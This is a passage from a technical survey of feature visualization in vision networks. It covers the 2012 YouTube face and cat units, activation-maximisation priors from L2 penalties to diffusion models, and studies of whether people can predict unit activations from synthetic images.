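The share of faces in the test set also matters. If the face unit's threshold is set so that 80% of faces exceed it, about 17% of distractors must exceed it too. If 3% of 10,000 patches like those in the training frames were faces, 240 of the 300 faces and about 1,650 other patches would exceed the threshold, so only about one in eight of the patches above it would be a face. A higher threshold would raise that proportion but miss more faces.

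In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue that hits and false alarms should determine whether a unit is called a detector. They suggest a fairly lenient standard, which requires more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at some threshold. The face unit very likely passes on Le and colleagues' test set, since its published score implies more hits than misses if it made at least about 260 false alarms. The cat unit has more hits than false alarms, but it has more hits than misses only if it made at least 2,160 false alarms, and the published score isn't enough to determine whether it did. Neither unit would be likely to pass on ordinary video frames with the same threshold.

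A strict grandmother cell responds more to every member of its class than to anything else. Gale and colleagues use this definition and cite small recurrent networks, trained to recall lists of words, in which some units meet it for a letter or a word. Such a unit would have a threshold that separates its class from everything else without error. The face unit falls far short of this standard, since its best threshold misclassified 18.3% of the images.

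### What the pictures added

Le and colleagues also pictured each unit in two ways. They collected the test images that activated it most, 48 of them for the face unit, and they made a synthetic image by activation maximisation, using the same basic search as in 2009 with the length of the image fixed at 1. (The paper's formula has "arg min" where it should have "arg max".) The synthetic image for the face unit looks like a face, and the one for the cat unit looks like a cat's face. They took the pictures as confirmation that the face unit "indeed learns the concept of faces".

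The top-activating examples add little to the score. Le and colleagues had picked the unit because it separated faces from distractors in this same set, where more than a third of the images are faces, so the top 48 were likely to be faces. The examples also show only the extreme end of the unit's range, which can be misleading. Gale and colleagues examined a unit in AlexNet and found that 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most showed Monarch butterflies. But those 59 were only 5% of the dataset's 1,241 Monarch photographs, and the unit's activation was exactly zero for 72 of the other Monarch photographs.

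The synthetic image is more useful because the search for it used neither the labels nor the test photographs. The faces in the test set came from one collection and the distractors from another. The two could differ in framing, lighting or background, so a unit might score well by responding to one of those differences. If the face unit had done this, its synthetic image would probably not have looked like a face. The image therefore makes it much more plausible that the unit responds to the arrangement of a face.

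The synthetic image can't show how often the face unit is wrong. An error rate depends on a threshold and on the unit's activations for thousands of ordinary images, while the search finds only the image that activates the unit most. A very low threshold would classify every image as a face and a very high one would miss every face, but the synthetic image would be the same. Two units could also share the same best image even though one's activation drops quickly as images become less face-like and the other's drops so slowly that clocks and dinner plates also pass its threshold.

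One picture also shows a face at only one size, position and angle. Le and colleagues tested other sizes and positions by rescaling and shifting ten face images and plotting the unit's average response. For rotation, they used ten sequences of photographs of heads turning away from the camera. The response stayed strong in all three tests, which is a substantial result for a network without shared weights. But ten faces is a small sample, and an average can hide individual failures. The tests also used only faces, so they do not show what else the unit responds to.

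In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained a car classifier on top of the same network's last layer. They then found alterations to photographs of cars that were hard to see but stopped the classifier from recognising cars it had previously recognised. This result concerns a classifier that reads many units, not the face unit itself, but it shows that tolerance to shifts and rotations doesn't guarantee stability in general.

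### Training without faces, and no training at all

If the unit became selective because the network had seen faces, training without faces should remove the selectivity. Le and colleagues used the OpenCV detector to find and delete the training images that contained a face, then trained the network again. The best unit now scored 72.5% on faces, slightly below the best linear filter.

Retraining the network without the frames in which a detector found faces provides the paper's best evidence that the face unit depends partly on faces in the training data. The evidence is imperfect because deleting those frames also removed many examples of hair, shoulders and indoor lighting, and the detector would have missed some faces. The retrained network's best unit still scored higher than the untrained network's, which reached 67.0%, so perhaps 5 or 6 points of the gain from training didn't require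 recognisable faces.

Later work found face-selective units in a network with random weights, although the untrained network's score suggests that such weights do almost nothing. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested AlexNet with random weights on greyscale images of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 units out of 43,264 responded significantly more to faces than to the other images. Their weaker response to scrambled faces suggests that the arrangement of the parts mattered, not just the parts. Baek and colleagues also produced preferred images for these units by two methods, only one of which used an image generator trained on photographs. Both gave face-like configurations.

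A face-like picture therefore does not prove that a unit has learned about faces. The two results are compatible because a unit can respond reliably more to faces on average and still be poor at classifying individual photographs. Baek and colleagues used images matched for brightness, contrast and size, whereas Le and colleagues' photographs varied freely.

Baek and colleagues then trained the network to classify images. The units' selectivity for faces fell when recognisable faces were removed from the training set and rose when extra ones were added, in line with Le and colleagues' control. But it also fell after training on ordinary ImageNet, which has many photographs with faces but no class for them. These networks learned from labels, so a unit for faces may have been of little use, whereas an autoencoder has to reconstruct whatever appears in the frame.

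### The case for and against a cat detector

Le and colleagues write that they used a "hold-out test set" to discover the face unit. They held these images out from training, but used them both to choose the unit and its threshold and to report its score. They did the same for the cat unit. This makes the scores too high, because the best-scoring unit out of a very large number scores well partly by chance.

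Choosing the best unit on the test images probably inflated its accuracy only slightly. For one unit with a fixed threshold, chance variation in a sample of 37,000 images shifts the accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, so even the luckiest of many millions of candidates would gain only about a point. The baselines had the same advantage, since Le and colleagues chose the best linear filter and the best untrained unit on the same images with the same 20 thresholds. The untrained network had as many units to choose from, and the trained one beat it by 14.7 points on faces and 8.8 on cats. Choosing the unit on half of the images and scoring it on the other half would easily have removed the doubt, but it would hardly have changed the result.

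A more serious problem is that the procedure always produces a highest-scoring unit. If Le and colleagues had collected 10,000 photographs of coffee mugs, some unit would have come first, and its score would have been at least about 64.8%, because a threshold at the top of a unit's range labels every image as not a mug. Whether the highest-scoring unit deserves its name depends on how far its score exceeds the baselines and on what the distractors are.

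The distractors for the cat unit were random ImageNet pictures, which include some dogs and foxes but are mostly easy to tell from a cat's face. The paper gives no score for cats against dogs or against human faces. A unit that responded to any furry face with two forward-facing eyes could have done well on this test. The synthetic image supports the name, but it can't rule out a unit that responds to cats and foxes alike. The evidence supports saying that the unit responds more to cat faces than to most other pictures, which is a weaker claim than calling it a "cat detector".

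It is also unclear whether single units were the right things to test. Szegedy and colleagues took random weighted combinations of the units in a layer and found the images that gave each combination its highest value. On digits and on AlexNet, these images seemed to have as much in common as the top-activating images for single units, though they judged this by eye and didn't try it on the video network. Le and colleagues lacked a baseline of this kind, which they could have made by scoring many random combinations of top-layer units on the same test images. If some of these had also reached 75% on cats, the cat unit would not have been special.

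The basic finding holds up. Also in 2012, Coates, Karpathy and Ng, in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, trained a clustering-based system on 57 million small patches cut at random from YouTube thumbnails. By their estimate, far fewer than one patch in a thousand contained a well-framed face. They used labelled faces to search 150,000 features, and the best feature did better than a linear classifier trained on labels (86% against 77%, on a measure that combines the share of faces found with the share of detections that are correct). Because the patches were cut at random, the result can't be due to photographers placing faces in the centre of the picture. They say they used labels only "to probe the representation post hoc".

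A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, built a version of the video network with 1.8 billion weights on just three machines, with some help from Le. Its best units scored 88.2% on faces, 80.2% on upper bodies and 73.0% on cats, while the best units of an untrained network scored 64.8%, about the same as always answering "no". Coates and colleagues expected a network of 11 billion weights to do better, but it did worse on all three, with 69.4% on cats. The units are evidently reproducible.

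### The computer that taught itself about cats

News reports presented the experiment as a machine discovering cats. Owano (2012) wrote in *Google team*, a Phys.org report with a headline about self-teaching computers, that "Google's brain looked for cats". In a longer article in the Taipei Times (2012), Jeff Dean, one of the researchers, said of the network, "We never told it during the training: 'This is a cat.'" He added, "It basically invented the concept of a cat."

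Dean's first remark is accurate, and it describes the surprising part of the work, since many people had doubted that a unit this selective could form without labels. The second is overstated, because the researchers themselves looked for cats. They knew cats are common on YouTube, so they collected 10,000 pictures of cats and checked every unit against them.

Dean and Ng (2012) were more careful in their own post for Google's blog, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*. They wrote that one artificial neuron "learned to respond strongly to pictures of... cats", and put "discovered" in quotation marks when they said the network had discovered what a cat looked like. Ng was also wary of comparisons with the brain. In the newspaper article, he called the likeness between the network's weights and synapses "a loose and frankly awful analogy".

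The newspaper article also conflated two experiments. It mentioned a large improvement in recognising some 20,000 kinds of object as though this came from the same learning without labels. Le and colleagues got that result by taking a network that had first learned from unlabelled YouTube and ImageNet pictures, adding a classifier on top, and training the whole network on labelled ImageNet photographs. It then classified 15.8% of images correctly across about 22,000 categories. The best earlier result was 9.3%, hence the widely quoted 70% improvement.

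Unlabelled data explains only about a third of the improvement that Dean and Ng credited to it. When Le and colleagues skipped the unlabelled stage and trained the same network on labels from a random start, it reached 13.6% accuracy. Including the unlabelled stage raised this by 2.2 points, to 15.8%.

The ImageNet result is now mainly of historical interest. Later in 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* introduced AlexNet, whose first guess was correct for 60.3% of images from a smaller set of 1,000 ImageNet classes. The two percentages aren't comparable, because choosing among 1,000 classes is much easier than choosing among 22,000. But AlexNet had only 60 million weights and learned from labels alone, and most work on activation maximisation over the next few years used networks of that kind.

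## Recognisable images for the units of photograph classifiers

The output units of a network trained on labelled photographs, such as AlexNet, have names from the start, so they are useful for testing activation maximisation. If the synthetic image for a "goose" unit shows only static, people can see that something has gone wrong, but nobody knows what the image for an unnamed hidden unit should look like. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, say they were the first to apply the method to an ImageNet classifier. They knew which unit to maximise for each class, so the hard part was producing a picture people could recognise.

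### Why plain gradient ascent gives noise

A network like AlexNet takes images of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, so the search adjusts 154,587 numbers, compared with 784 for an image of a digit. If it can adjust them freely, the activation rises quickly and the picture fills with fine, garish static. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) describe these images as collections of "hacks", such as extreme pixel values, regular fine-grained patterns, and copies of a motif with no overall arrangement.

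The large number of pixels is part of the reason. Close to any given image, the activation behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose the weights differ only in sign. If each of the 154,587 values moves one small step in the direction that raises the activation, the total effect is 154,587 times that of one step. If the values move by the same amount in random directions, most of the effects cancel and the total is typically about 393 times that of one step (the square root of 154,587). A faint pattern that follows the gradient is therefore some 400 times as effective as an equally faint random one, and it doesn't have to look like anything. The barely visible alterations that stopped a classifier from recognising cars work in much the same way.

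In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) attribute the fineness of the patterns partly to layers that skip positions. If a filter three pixels wide moves along a row two pixels at a time, its windows cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on. Apart from the first, every odd-numbered pixel lies in two windows and every even-numbered pixel in one. The gradient adds up the contributions from all the windows, so it tends to alternate between strong and weak even if the unit has no preference for stripes. In two dimensions, the result is a checkerboard.

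Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest another cause. In the first layer of their networks, activations averaged 90 for the five edge filters that detect the coarsest patterns and 5.4 for the five that detect the finest, because photographs vary more at coarse scales. A second-layer unit that uses both kinds may need larger weights on the fine ones. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it would favour changes in fine detail.

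### Penalising large pixel values

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the activation:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\right]$$

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty that is larger for images less like photographs, and λ sets the penalty's weight. If λ is zero, this is the plain search, and if λ is very large, the penalty almost entirely determines the image.

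Penalties also take rough account of how common each image is. The 2009 search did not, so it could score an isolated hook above an ordinary 3. The image that maximises a(x) − λR(x) also maximises e^a(x) · e^−λR(x), and the second factor acts as a crude estimate of how probable the image is. This is why people call R an image prior.

Simonyan and colleagues penalised the squared length of the image, ‖x‖², which is known as an L2 penalty. One pixel with a value of 10 adds as much to the penalty as a hundred pixels with a value of 1, so the penalty discourages images dominated by a few extreme pixels. For a first-layer unit, which computes w·x, the solution is x = w/(2λ). This is the same pattern as with the fixed-length constraint used in 2009, and λ sets only its contrast.

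The L2 penalty ignores how pixels are arranged. Shuffling a photograph's pixels into static leaves its L2 norm unchanged, so the penalty does not favour smooth shapes over noise. Images made with this penalty show several aspects of a class jumbled together, and Yosinski and colleagues later described them as "slightly discernible".

Simonyan and colleagues' second choice, to maximise a class's score rather than its probability, has lasted longer. A classifier gives each class a score, then converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. They chose the score because the probability can rise without any more evidence for the class. If one class scores 5 and the only other class scores 4, the first has a probability of 73%. Lowering the second score to 0 raises this to 99%, though the first score is still 5. When they maximised the probability instead, the images were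 less clear. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also got better images from scores, but suggest the reason may be that softmax is harder to optimise through.

Simonyan and colleagues judged these images by eye. The measurements in their paper are of a related technique, which uses the gradient for a single photograph to locate the object in it. That technique had a 46.4% error rate in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, compared with 29.9% for the winner.

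### Blurring, clipping and total variation

Yosinski and colleagues replaced the penalty with a repair after each step. The search takes a step that raises the activation, then applies an operation r that makes the image slightly more regular:

$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x + \eta\, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right)$$

They tried four operations. The first multiplies every pixel value by a number just below 1, which has the same effect as an L2 penalty. The second blurs the image, which removes fine detail before it can build up.

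The other two operations clear the background. The gradient is rarely exactly zero, so even pixels far from the main object drift towards some pattern that raises the activation a little. The first operation sets the faintest pixels to zero, and the second does the same to the pixels that contribute least to the activation. Measuring the contributions exactly would mean deleting each of the 51,529 pixels in turn and running the network again, so the second operation estimates each one by multiplying the pixel's values by their gradients.

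Too much shrinking makes the search fail, too much clipping makes the picture harder to understand, and too much blurring removes real edges along with the noise. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that complemented one another, some producing coarse shapes and others fine detail or sparse outlines. They report that people can guess the class from a set of these images in nearly every case, but give no count.

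Choosing settings because the images look right makes sense for output units, because their names are known. For hidden units, the same settings favour recognisable objects whether or not the unit responds to any. The images can still add information. For one hidden channel, the nine top-activating examples all showed dog faces, but the synthetic images also contained traces of flowers. When the researchers pointed a webcam at a flowered blanket, the channel responded to the flowers.

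Total variation is a penalty with a similar effect to blurring. Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015 for reconstructing images from a network's activations. In a common form it adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \left( |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}| \right)$$

The pixel rows 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 and 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 both have a squared length of 4, so the L2 penalty is the same for each. Their total variations are 7 and 1, so a total variation penalty is much lower for the row with the single clean edge. It still penalises that edge, though, and the picture for a unit that responds to fur, gravel or a honeycomb will be smoother than it should be.

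### Random shifts, waves and variety

A pattern of noise usually activates a unit strongly only if every pixel is in exactly the right place. In 2015 Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka therefore shifted the image a few pixels at random before each step, a technique known as jitter. A one-pixel shift swaps the light and dark pixels of a fine checkerboard, so one step cancels much of the pattern that another added. But an eye or a wheel still activates the unit after a small shift.

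Their work at Google also produced DeepDream, whose hallucinatory pictures became famous. DeepDream maximises a different objective, the sum of the squared activations of a whole layer, so its pictures don't isolate what any one unit responds to. For a unit with activation a, the gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so each unit influences the image in proportion to how active it already is. A cloud that slightly activates some dog units becomes more dog-like with every step.

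Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined several remedies on GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. At each of 2,560 steps, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. This gives a less precise picture for a unit tuned to one exact position or angle, but the changes are too small for this to matter much.

They also searched in Fourier space. Any image is a sum of striped waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Instead of adjusting pixels, the search adjusts a list of numbers z that determine the waves:

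$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

Here 𝓕⁻¹ adds up the waves to make an image, and w multiplies each wave by a factor that is smaller for finer waves. In plain gradient ascent the factor applies twice, once when the gradient passes back to z and again when the change in z becomes a change in the image. If a wave ten times as fine has a factor a tenth as large, it grows a hundredth as fast for the same gradient, so coarse structure has time to form before noise dominates the image.

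This change alters the route the search takes, and so the peak it is likely to reach, without ruling out any image or moving any peak. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert were unsure whether to call it a prior, since fine patterns can still form if the gradient keeps pointing towards them.

Their last addition addresses the problem of having only one picture per unit by generating several at once, with a diversity term that rewards differences between them. For each image they record how strongly every pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions, and the term penalises similarity between these records. For one unit, the ordinary search gave what looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. The varied images included some without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. The examples that activated the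 unit most supported this, and one of them was a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

The diversity term also has a drawback, because pushing the images to differ can introduce things unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes. The article has no measurements of how well any of these techniques work, so the evidence for them is its many pictures.

### Fixing the strength of each wave

The Fourier method worked well on GoogLeNet but poorly on later, deeper networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) tested it on a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts the image into patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others. They made ten images for each of its 1,000 output units and measured the average strength of each wave. The images had far more energy in fine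 waves than photographs do, even though the method slows the growth of those waves.

Their method, MACO, doesn't let the fine waves grow at all. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is the position of its crests. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and searches only over the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi\; \mathbb{E}_\tau \left[ a\!\left(\tau\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\, e^{i\varphi})\right)\right) \right], \qquad r = \text{average of } |\mathcal{F}(\text{photograph})|$$

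Here r is the set of fixed magnitudes, φ the phases, and τ a random crop with some added noise. Fixing the magnitudes leaves no λ to choose and halves the number of values the search must adjust. Fel and colleagues vary the phases because people recognise objects mainly by phase. An edge, for instance, appears where the crests of many waves line up.

The average spectrum of photographs is a fairly modest prior. It fixes how much fine detail an image has but not what shapes it contains, so if a shark appears in the picture, its outline must come from the network. Every MACO image has the average amount of fine detail, although a photograph of clear sky has less and one of gravel has more. Even the image for a unit that responds to smooth surfaces must therefore contain that much fine detail somewhere. Fel and colleagues make it less distracting with a transparency mask, which fades out the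 areas where the gradient was weak throughout the search.

The older Fourier method may work on some transformers. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied it to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They report red and black spots for the "ladybug" unit in all four networks, though the transformer's images were more diffuse. For the transformer's hidden layers, they maximised the sum, over all patches, of one number in each patch's internal description. They found fine textures in the first layers and more organised patterns by the fifth. They judged all of this by eye and knew which class they were looking for.

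### Searching inside an image generator

Fel and colleagues wanted to avoid learned priors, which since 2016 had given much more realistic pictures. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a second network, a generator, that turns a code (a list of numbers) into a realistic image. Their search never touches the pixels directly. It looks for the code whose image most activates the unit:

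$$y^* = \arg\max_y \left[\, a(G(y)) - \lambda \|y\| \,\right]$$

Here y is the code and G(y) is the image that the generator makes from it. At each step the search computes the gradient for the pixels as before, then carries it back through the generator to find how each number in the code should change. The weights of both networks stay fixed. Static is no longer a danger because the generator can hardly produce it.

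The generator came from earlier work by Dosovitskiy and Brox. They ran photographs through CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and trained the generator to rebuild each photograph from the activations of one layer. They also trained a third network to distinguish the rebuilt images from real ones, and trained the generator to produce images that this network would classify as real. Nguyen and colleagues found that the generator worked best with codes (activations) from CaffeNet's first fully connected layer. Codes from lower layers produced repeated fragments, probably because each number in them controls only a small area of the image, and nothing determines whether the whole image should contain one robin or four.

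The images look almost like photographs, with a single table lamp or a candle in a plausible setting. But the generator learned from photographs, so it may add realistic detail that has nothing to do with the unit. The image for a unit that responds only to a bird's colouring could still show a whole bird, because the generator has learned that such colours appear on birds.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this objection by training three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered copies of those classes. To make the copies for the first classifier, they cut the photographs into quarters and reassembled them in random order. For the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. With the same generator as before, the units for altered classes gave pictures of cut-up, miscoloured or blurry objects, while the units for ordinary classes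 mostly gave normal ones. So the generator can produce unnatural images when a unit responds to them, and some of the realism in the ordinary pictures comes from the classifier.

The pictures for some classes showed patches of texture or part of an object instead of one whole, centred object. Nguyen and colleagues found that only 2% of the training photographs for "school bus" and 3% for "tabby cat" showed the object in a standard view, compared with 49% for "brambling", a small bird. They moved the standard views from five such classes into separate new classes and retrained the network. The pictures for the new units showed whole buses and standing cats.

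These tests don't remove the objection. They changed conspicuous properties of whole classes and tested output units that had learned those properties from labels. A hidden unit with a subtler preference might fail to override the generator. The pictures also got worse as the classifier became less like CaffeNet. GoogLeNet's were worse than CaffeNet's, and the 50-layer ResNet's were worse still. Both networks classify photographs better than CaffeNet, so the decline can't mean that they learned less about the classes. The generator probably works best with the network it was built from, although Nguyen and colleagues also mention that gradients may pass less well through deeper networks.

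Using this generator on networks trained without labels raises another problem, because CaffeNet learned from the 1,000 ImageNet classes and the codes therefore describe images by features that help tell those classes apart. If the generator produced a clear picture of a cat for a unit from an unlabelled network, labelled training would already have shaped the picture before anyone named the unit.

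### Matching photographs instead of maximising

The newest methods use photographs more directly. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of 50 reference photographs. This matching replaces activation maximisation.

To compare distributions, VITAL sorts the activations of each channel. Suppose a channel has four positions, and its activations on the synthetic image are 0.2, 3.0, 0.1 and 2.5. On the reference photographs, the sorted activations average 0, 0, 0.4 and 2.0. The highest value, 3.0, gets the target 2.0; the second highest, 2.5, gets 0.4; and the other two get 0. The search changes the image to bring the values closer to these targets. The photographs have only one strong response, so the search suppresses the second one in the synthetic image. Ordinary activation maximisation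 would have favoured it, which is why its pictures so often repeat the same motif.

Görgün and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, to test how recognisable the images were. CLIP can pick the class name that best fits a picture. This table gives the percentage of images for which it picked the right class from ImageNet's 1,000. ResNet50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, and the other two models are vision transformers.

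| Source of the images | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 69.1 | 65.7 | 64.8 | 65.8 |
| VITAL | 66.6 | 63.5 | 68.2 | 56.0 |
| MACO | 12.9 | 7.2 | 3.9 | 17.5 |
| Fourier search | 6.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 10.3 |

In a study, 58 participants gave VITAL's pictures a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 roughly ten times as often as pictures from other methods, both for how well they fitted a class name and for how well they matched the photographs that activate a hidden unit. Participants' own descriptions of VITAL's pictures were also closer to the true class name.

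The comparison with MACO is probably less one-sided than it looks in the table. Görgün and colleagues ran MACO on small random crops, each enlarged to full size before entering the network. The search therefore tends to fill the image with small copies of a motif that activate the unit when enlarged, whereas CLIP judged the whole image. They also found that people could read MACO's pictures more easily at a higher resolution, yet CLIP's score for ResNet50 then fell from 12.9% to 1.6%, so CLIP's recognition rate is evidently an unreliable guide to what people can read.

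A bigger reservation is that VITAL's picture of a class may not show what the output unit responds to. The reference photographs for the "pineapple" unit are 50 random photographs labelled "pineapple", and the standard version of the search compares only the layers before the output, so the quantity being optimised doesn't include the pineapple unit's activation. The picture shows what those layers retain about pineapples, and it could look just as good if the output unit relied on one small part of the fruit.

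Görgün and colleagues can make the picture depend on the chosen unit again by weighting each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributes to that unit. With these weights, the picture for "agaric", a mushroom, lost its stem and background and kept the cap and the colour beneath it. The researchers acknowledge a trade-off between making a picture easy for people to understand and keeping it faithful to the network's reasoning.

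For hidden units, VITAL always uses the weights and takes its references from the image patches that activate the unit most, so it needs no labels. On 90 hidden units of ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared the synthetic images with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. In a random pairing of a synthetic image with one of these photographs, the synthetic image had the higher activation 56% of the time for VITAL, 31% for the Fourier search and 26% for MACO. It is odd that methods that maximise activation usually produced lower activations than the photographs, and the enlarged crops may be the cause here too. VITAL's result is good, but its images imitate the patches, so anything misleading about the patches carries over to the images.

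### Diffusion models as priors

Since 2016, diffusion models have become the standard image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image appears, often guided by a written prompt. Two methods from 2025, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, search for the prompt whose images activate a unit most on average. DiffExplainer's pictures are the images the model generates from that prompt.

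Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that such a search can only find what a prompt can express. That may be enough for an output unit called "goldfish", but a hidden unit may respond to a kind of curve or texture that has no name, or to several unrelated things. A method that works through language may also mislead anyone trying to name units, because it will return describable things even if the unit has no describable preference.

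Their own method, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model without searching for a prompt. They also object to looking for one best image, because the peak of a function can be quite unlike the images that usually make a unit active. They want a whole distribution of images that stays as close as possible to natural photographs while reaching a chosen average activation. The solution has a simple form:

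$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)}$$

Here p(x) is the probability of the image according to the diffusion model, a(x) is the unit's activation, and β sets how much the activation counts. Suppose an ordinary photograph has an activation of 8 and a strange texture has 10, but the photograph is 1,000 times as probable according to the diffusion model. With β = 1, the photograph is 135 times as likely as the texture. With β = 4, the texture is about three times as likely as the photograph. As β grows without limit, only the image with the highest activation remains, and the method becomes plain activation maximisation.

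EnergyDPS draws images from this distribution by adjusting the noisy image at each step of the diffusion model. It computes the gradient of the unit's activation on the model's current estimate of the finished image, then shifts the noisy image slightly in that direction.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on a convolutional version of DINOv3, which was trained without labels. They studied features found by a variant of the sparse autoencoder rather than single units. They tuned the methods to reach similar activations, a sensible precaution because a method could otherwise make clearer pictures by activating the feature less. For 100 random features, four people and two AI models rated sets of four images from 1 to 4 for how clearly each set conveyed a shared meaning, without knowing which method had made them. The people gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92, compared with 1.95 for DiffExplainer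 and 1.92 for MACO. The two AI models also preferred EnergyDPS.

The panel had only four people, who rated how clear the meaning was, not whether it was correct. The features had no known names to check against. Zhou and colleagues describe one feature as heart-shaped and another as wing-like, but say these labels are only summaries for the reader. They also concede that their prior may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural ones that matter for how the network works.

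### Features inside a diffusion model

Activation maximisation can also be applied to the diffusion model itself. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, compared raw channels with sparse autoencoder features in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. They ran the search on the latent because passing gradients through the decoder as well was about ten times slower and added more checkerboard noise. An extra penalty kept the latent's values between roughly −3 and 3, the range the decoder normally receives.

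The search also needed a good starting point. Szokalski and Modrzejewski started from an image they had generated while artificially strengthening the feature under study. When they started from random noise instead, the search ended in noise for every channel and feature they tested.

Starting from an image made with the feature's help could make the result circular, but one example is evidence against this. The pictures for feature 9984 consistently showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, although images made by strengthening the feature showed no such diagonal. The photographs and paintings that activated it most had different subjects but shared this diagonal composition, which is hard to notice without the synthetic images. The pictures for another feature showed human figures. Those for the raw channels were much less clear, and one showed a mixture of fur, eyes,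 paws and feathers.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the results by eye and do not report how many features produced clear images. The synthetic image for the diagonal feature raised that feature's activation to 10.6, while its normal maximum is 3 to 4, so Berkes and Wiskott's warning about stimuli far outside a unit's usual range applies.

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) applied activation maximisation to a sparse autoencoder feature of the small classifier ResNet-18 and got round objects with the dimples of a golf ball. The image confirmed a name that was already available, because Flovik had picked features by their average activation on labelled photographs of each class.

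### When the prior chooses the subject

A stronger prior makes the picture clearer, but more of the picture then comes from the prior. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert place the methods of their time on a scale from optimising without constraints, which gives noise, to searching a dataset, which gives real photographs with all their irrelevant content. Methods that use a generator are close to the dataset end.

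Zhou and colleagues guided a diffusion model with two quantities, the activation of a DINOv3 feature and the similarity, measured by CLIP, between the image and a fixed prompt. They kept the activation between 16 and 18 while raising the similarity score from 4 to 41, and the subject of the images changed completely. All of these images excite the feature about equally, so the activation alone can't determine which of them is the right picture of it. That choice comes from a prior.

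Even weak priors can change what an image appears to show. For one feature, Szokalski and Modrzejewski obtained a muddy texture like a crowd. When they shifted and rotated the latent more strongly during the search, the picture turned into cables. They prefer the cables, which also appear among the feature's top-activating examples, and suggest that the stronger setting helped the search escape from a poor local maximum. That is plausible, but without the examples there would have been little reason to choose cables over crowds.

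An output unit's label provides a check on its picture. If the "candle" unit gives a picture of a candle, the prior may have made the image clearer, but the candle is unlikely to be an accident. A hidden unit from an unlabelled network has no such check. The priors also differ in how much they rely on human classification. Blurring and jitter use none, and MACO needs only the average spectrum of a set of photographs. The 2016 generator depends on a network trained with labels, VITAL's pictures of classes use labelled photographs, and the prompt-based methods depend on captions that people wrote. With these stronger priors, a recognisable object is weaker evidence that an unlabelled network formed a unit for it.

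## Tests of whether people can predict a unit from its image

Researchers have mostly judged synthetic images by eye or, as in VITAL's user study, by asking people to rate them. But people may rate an image highly and still be unable to tell which photographs will activate the unit. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could make such predictions, using questions with right and wrong answers.

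### Choosing between two photographs

Each unit was a whole channel of InceptionV1, with its activation averaged over all positions in the image. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. Between the two groups were two new photographs, one from the top end of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom. The participant picked the one that seemed to activate the unit strongly, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned which answer was right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

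In some trials the reference images were synthetic, made with the Fourier search of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. In others they were photographs from ImageNet, which Borowski and colleagues had intended only as a baseline. The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic images and 92 ± 2% with photographs (the margins are two standard errors). They were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance.

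The gap between the scores for synthetic images (82%) and photographs (92%) is larger than it looks, because half of all guesses are right. If people know the answer in a share k of the trials and guess in the rest, they score k + (1 − k)/2. On this simple model, k is 64% for synthetic images and 84% for photographs, so people had to guess in 36% and 16% of the trials respectively.

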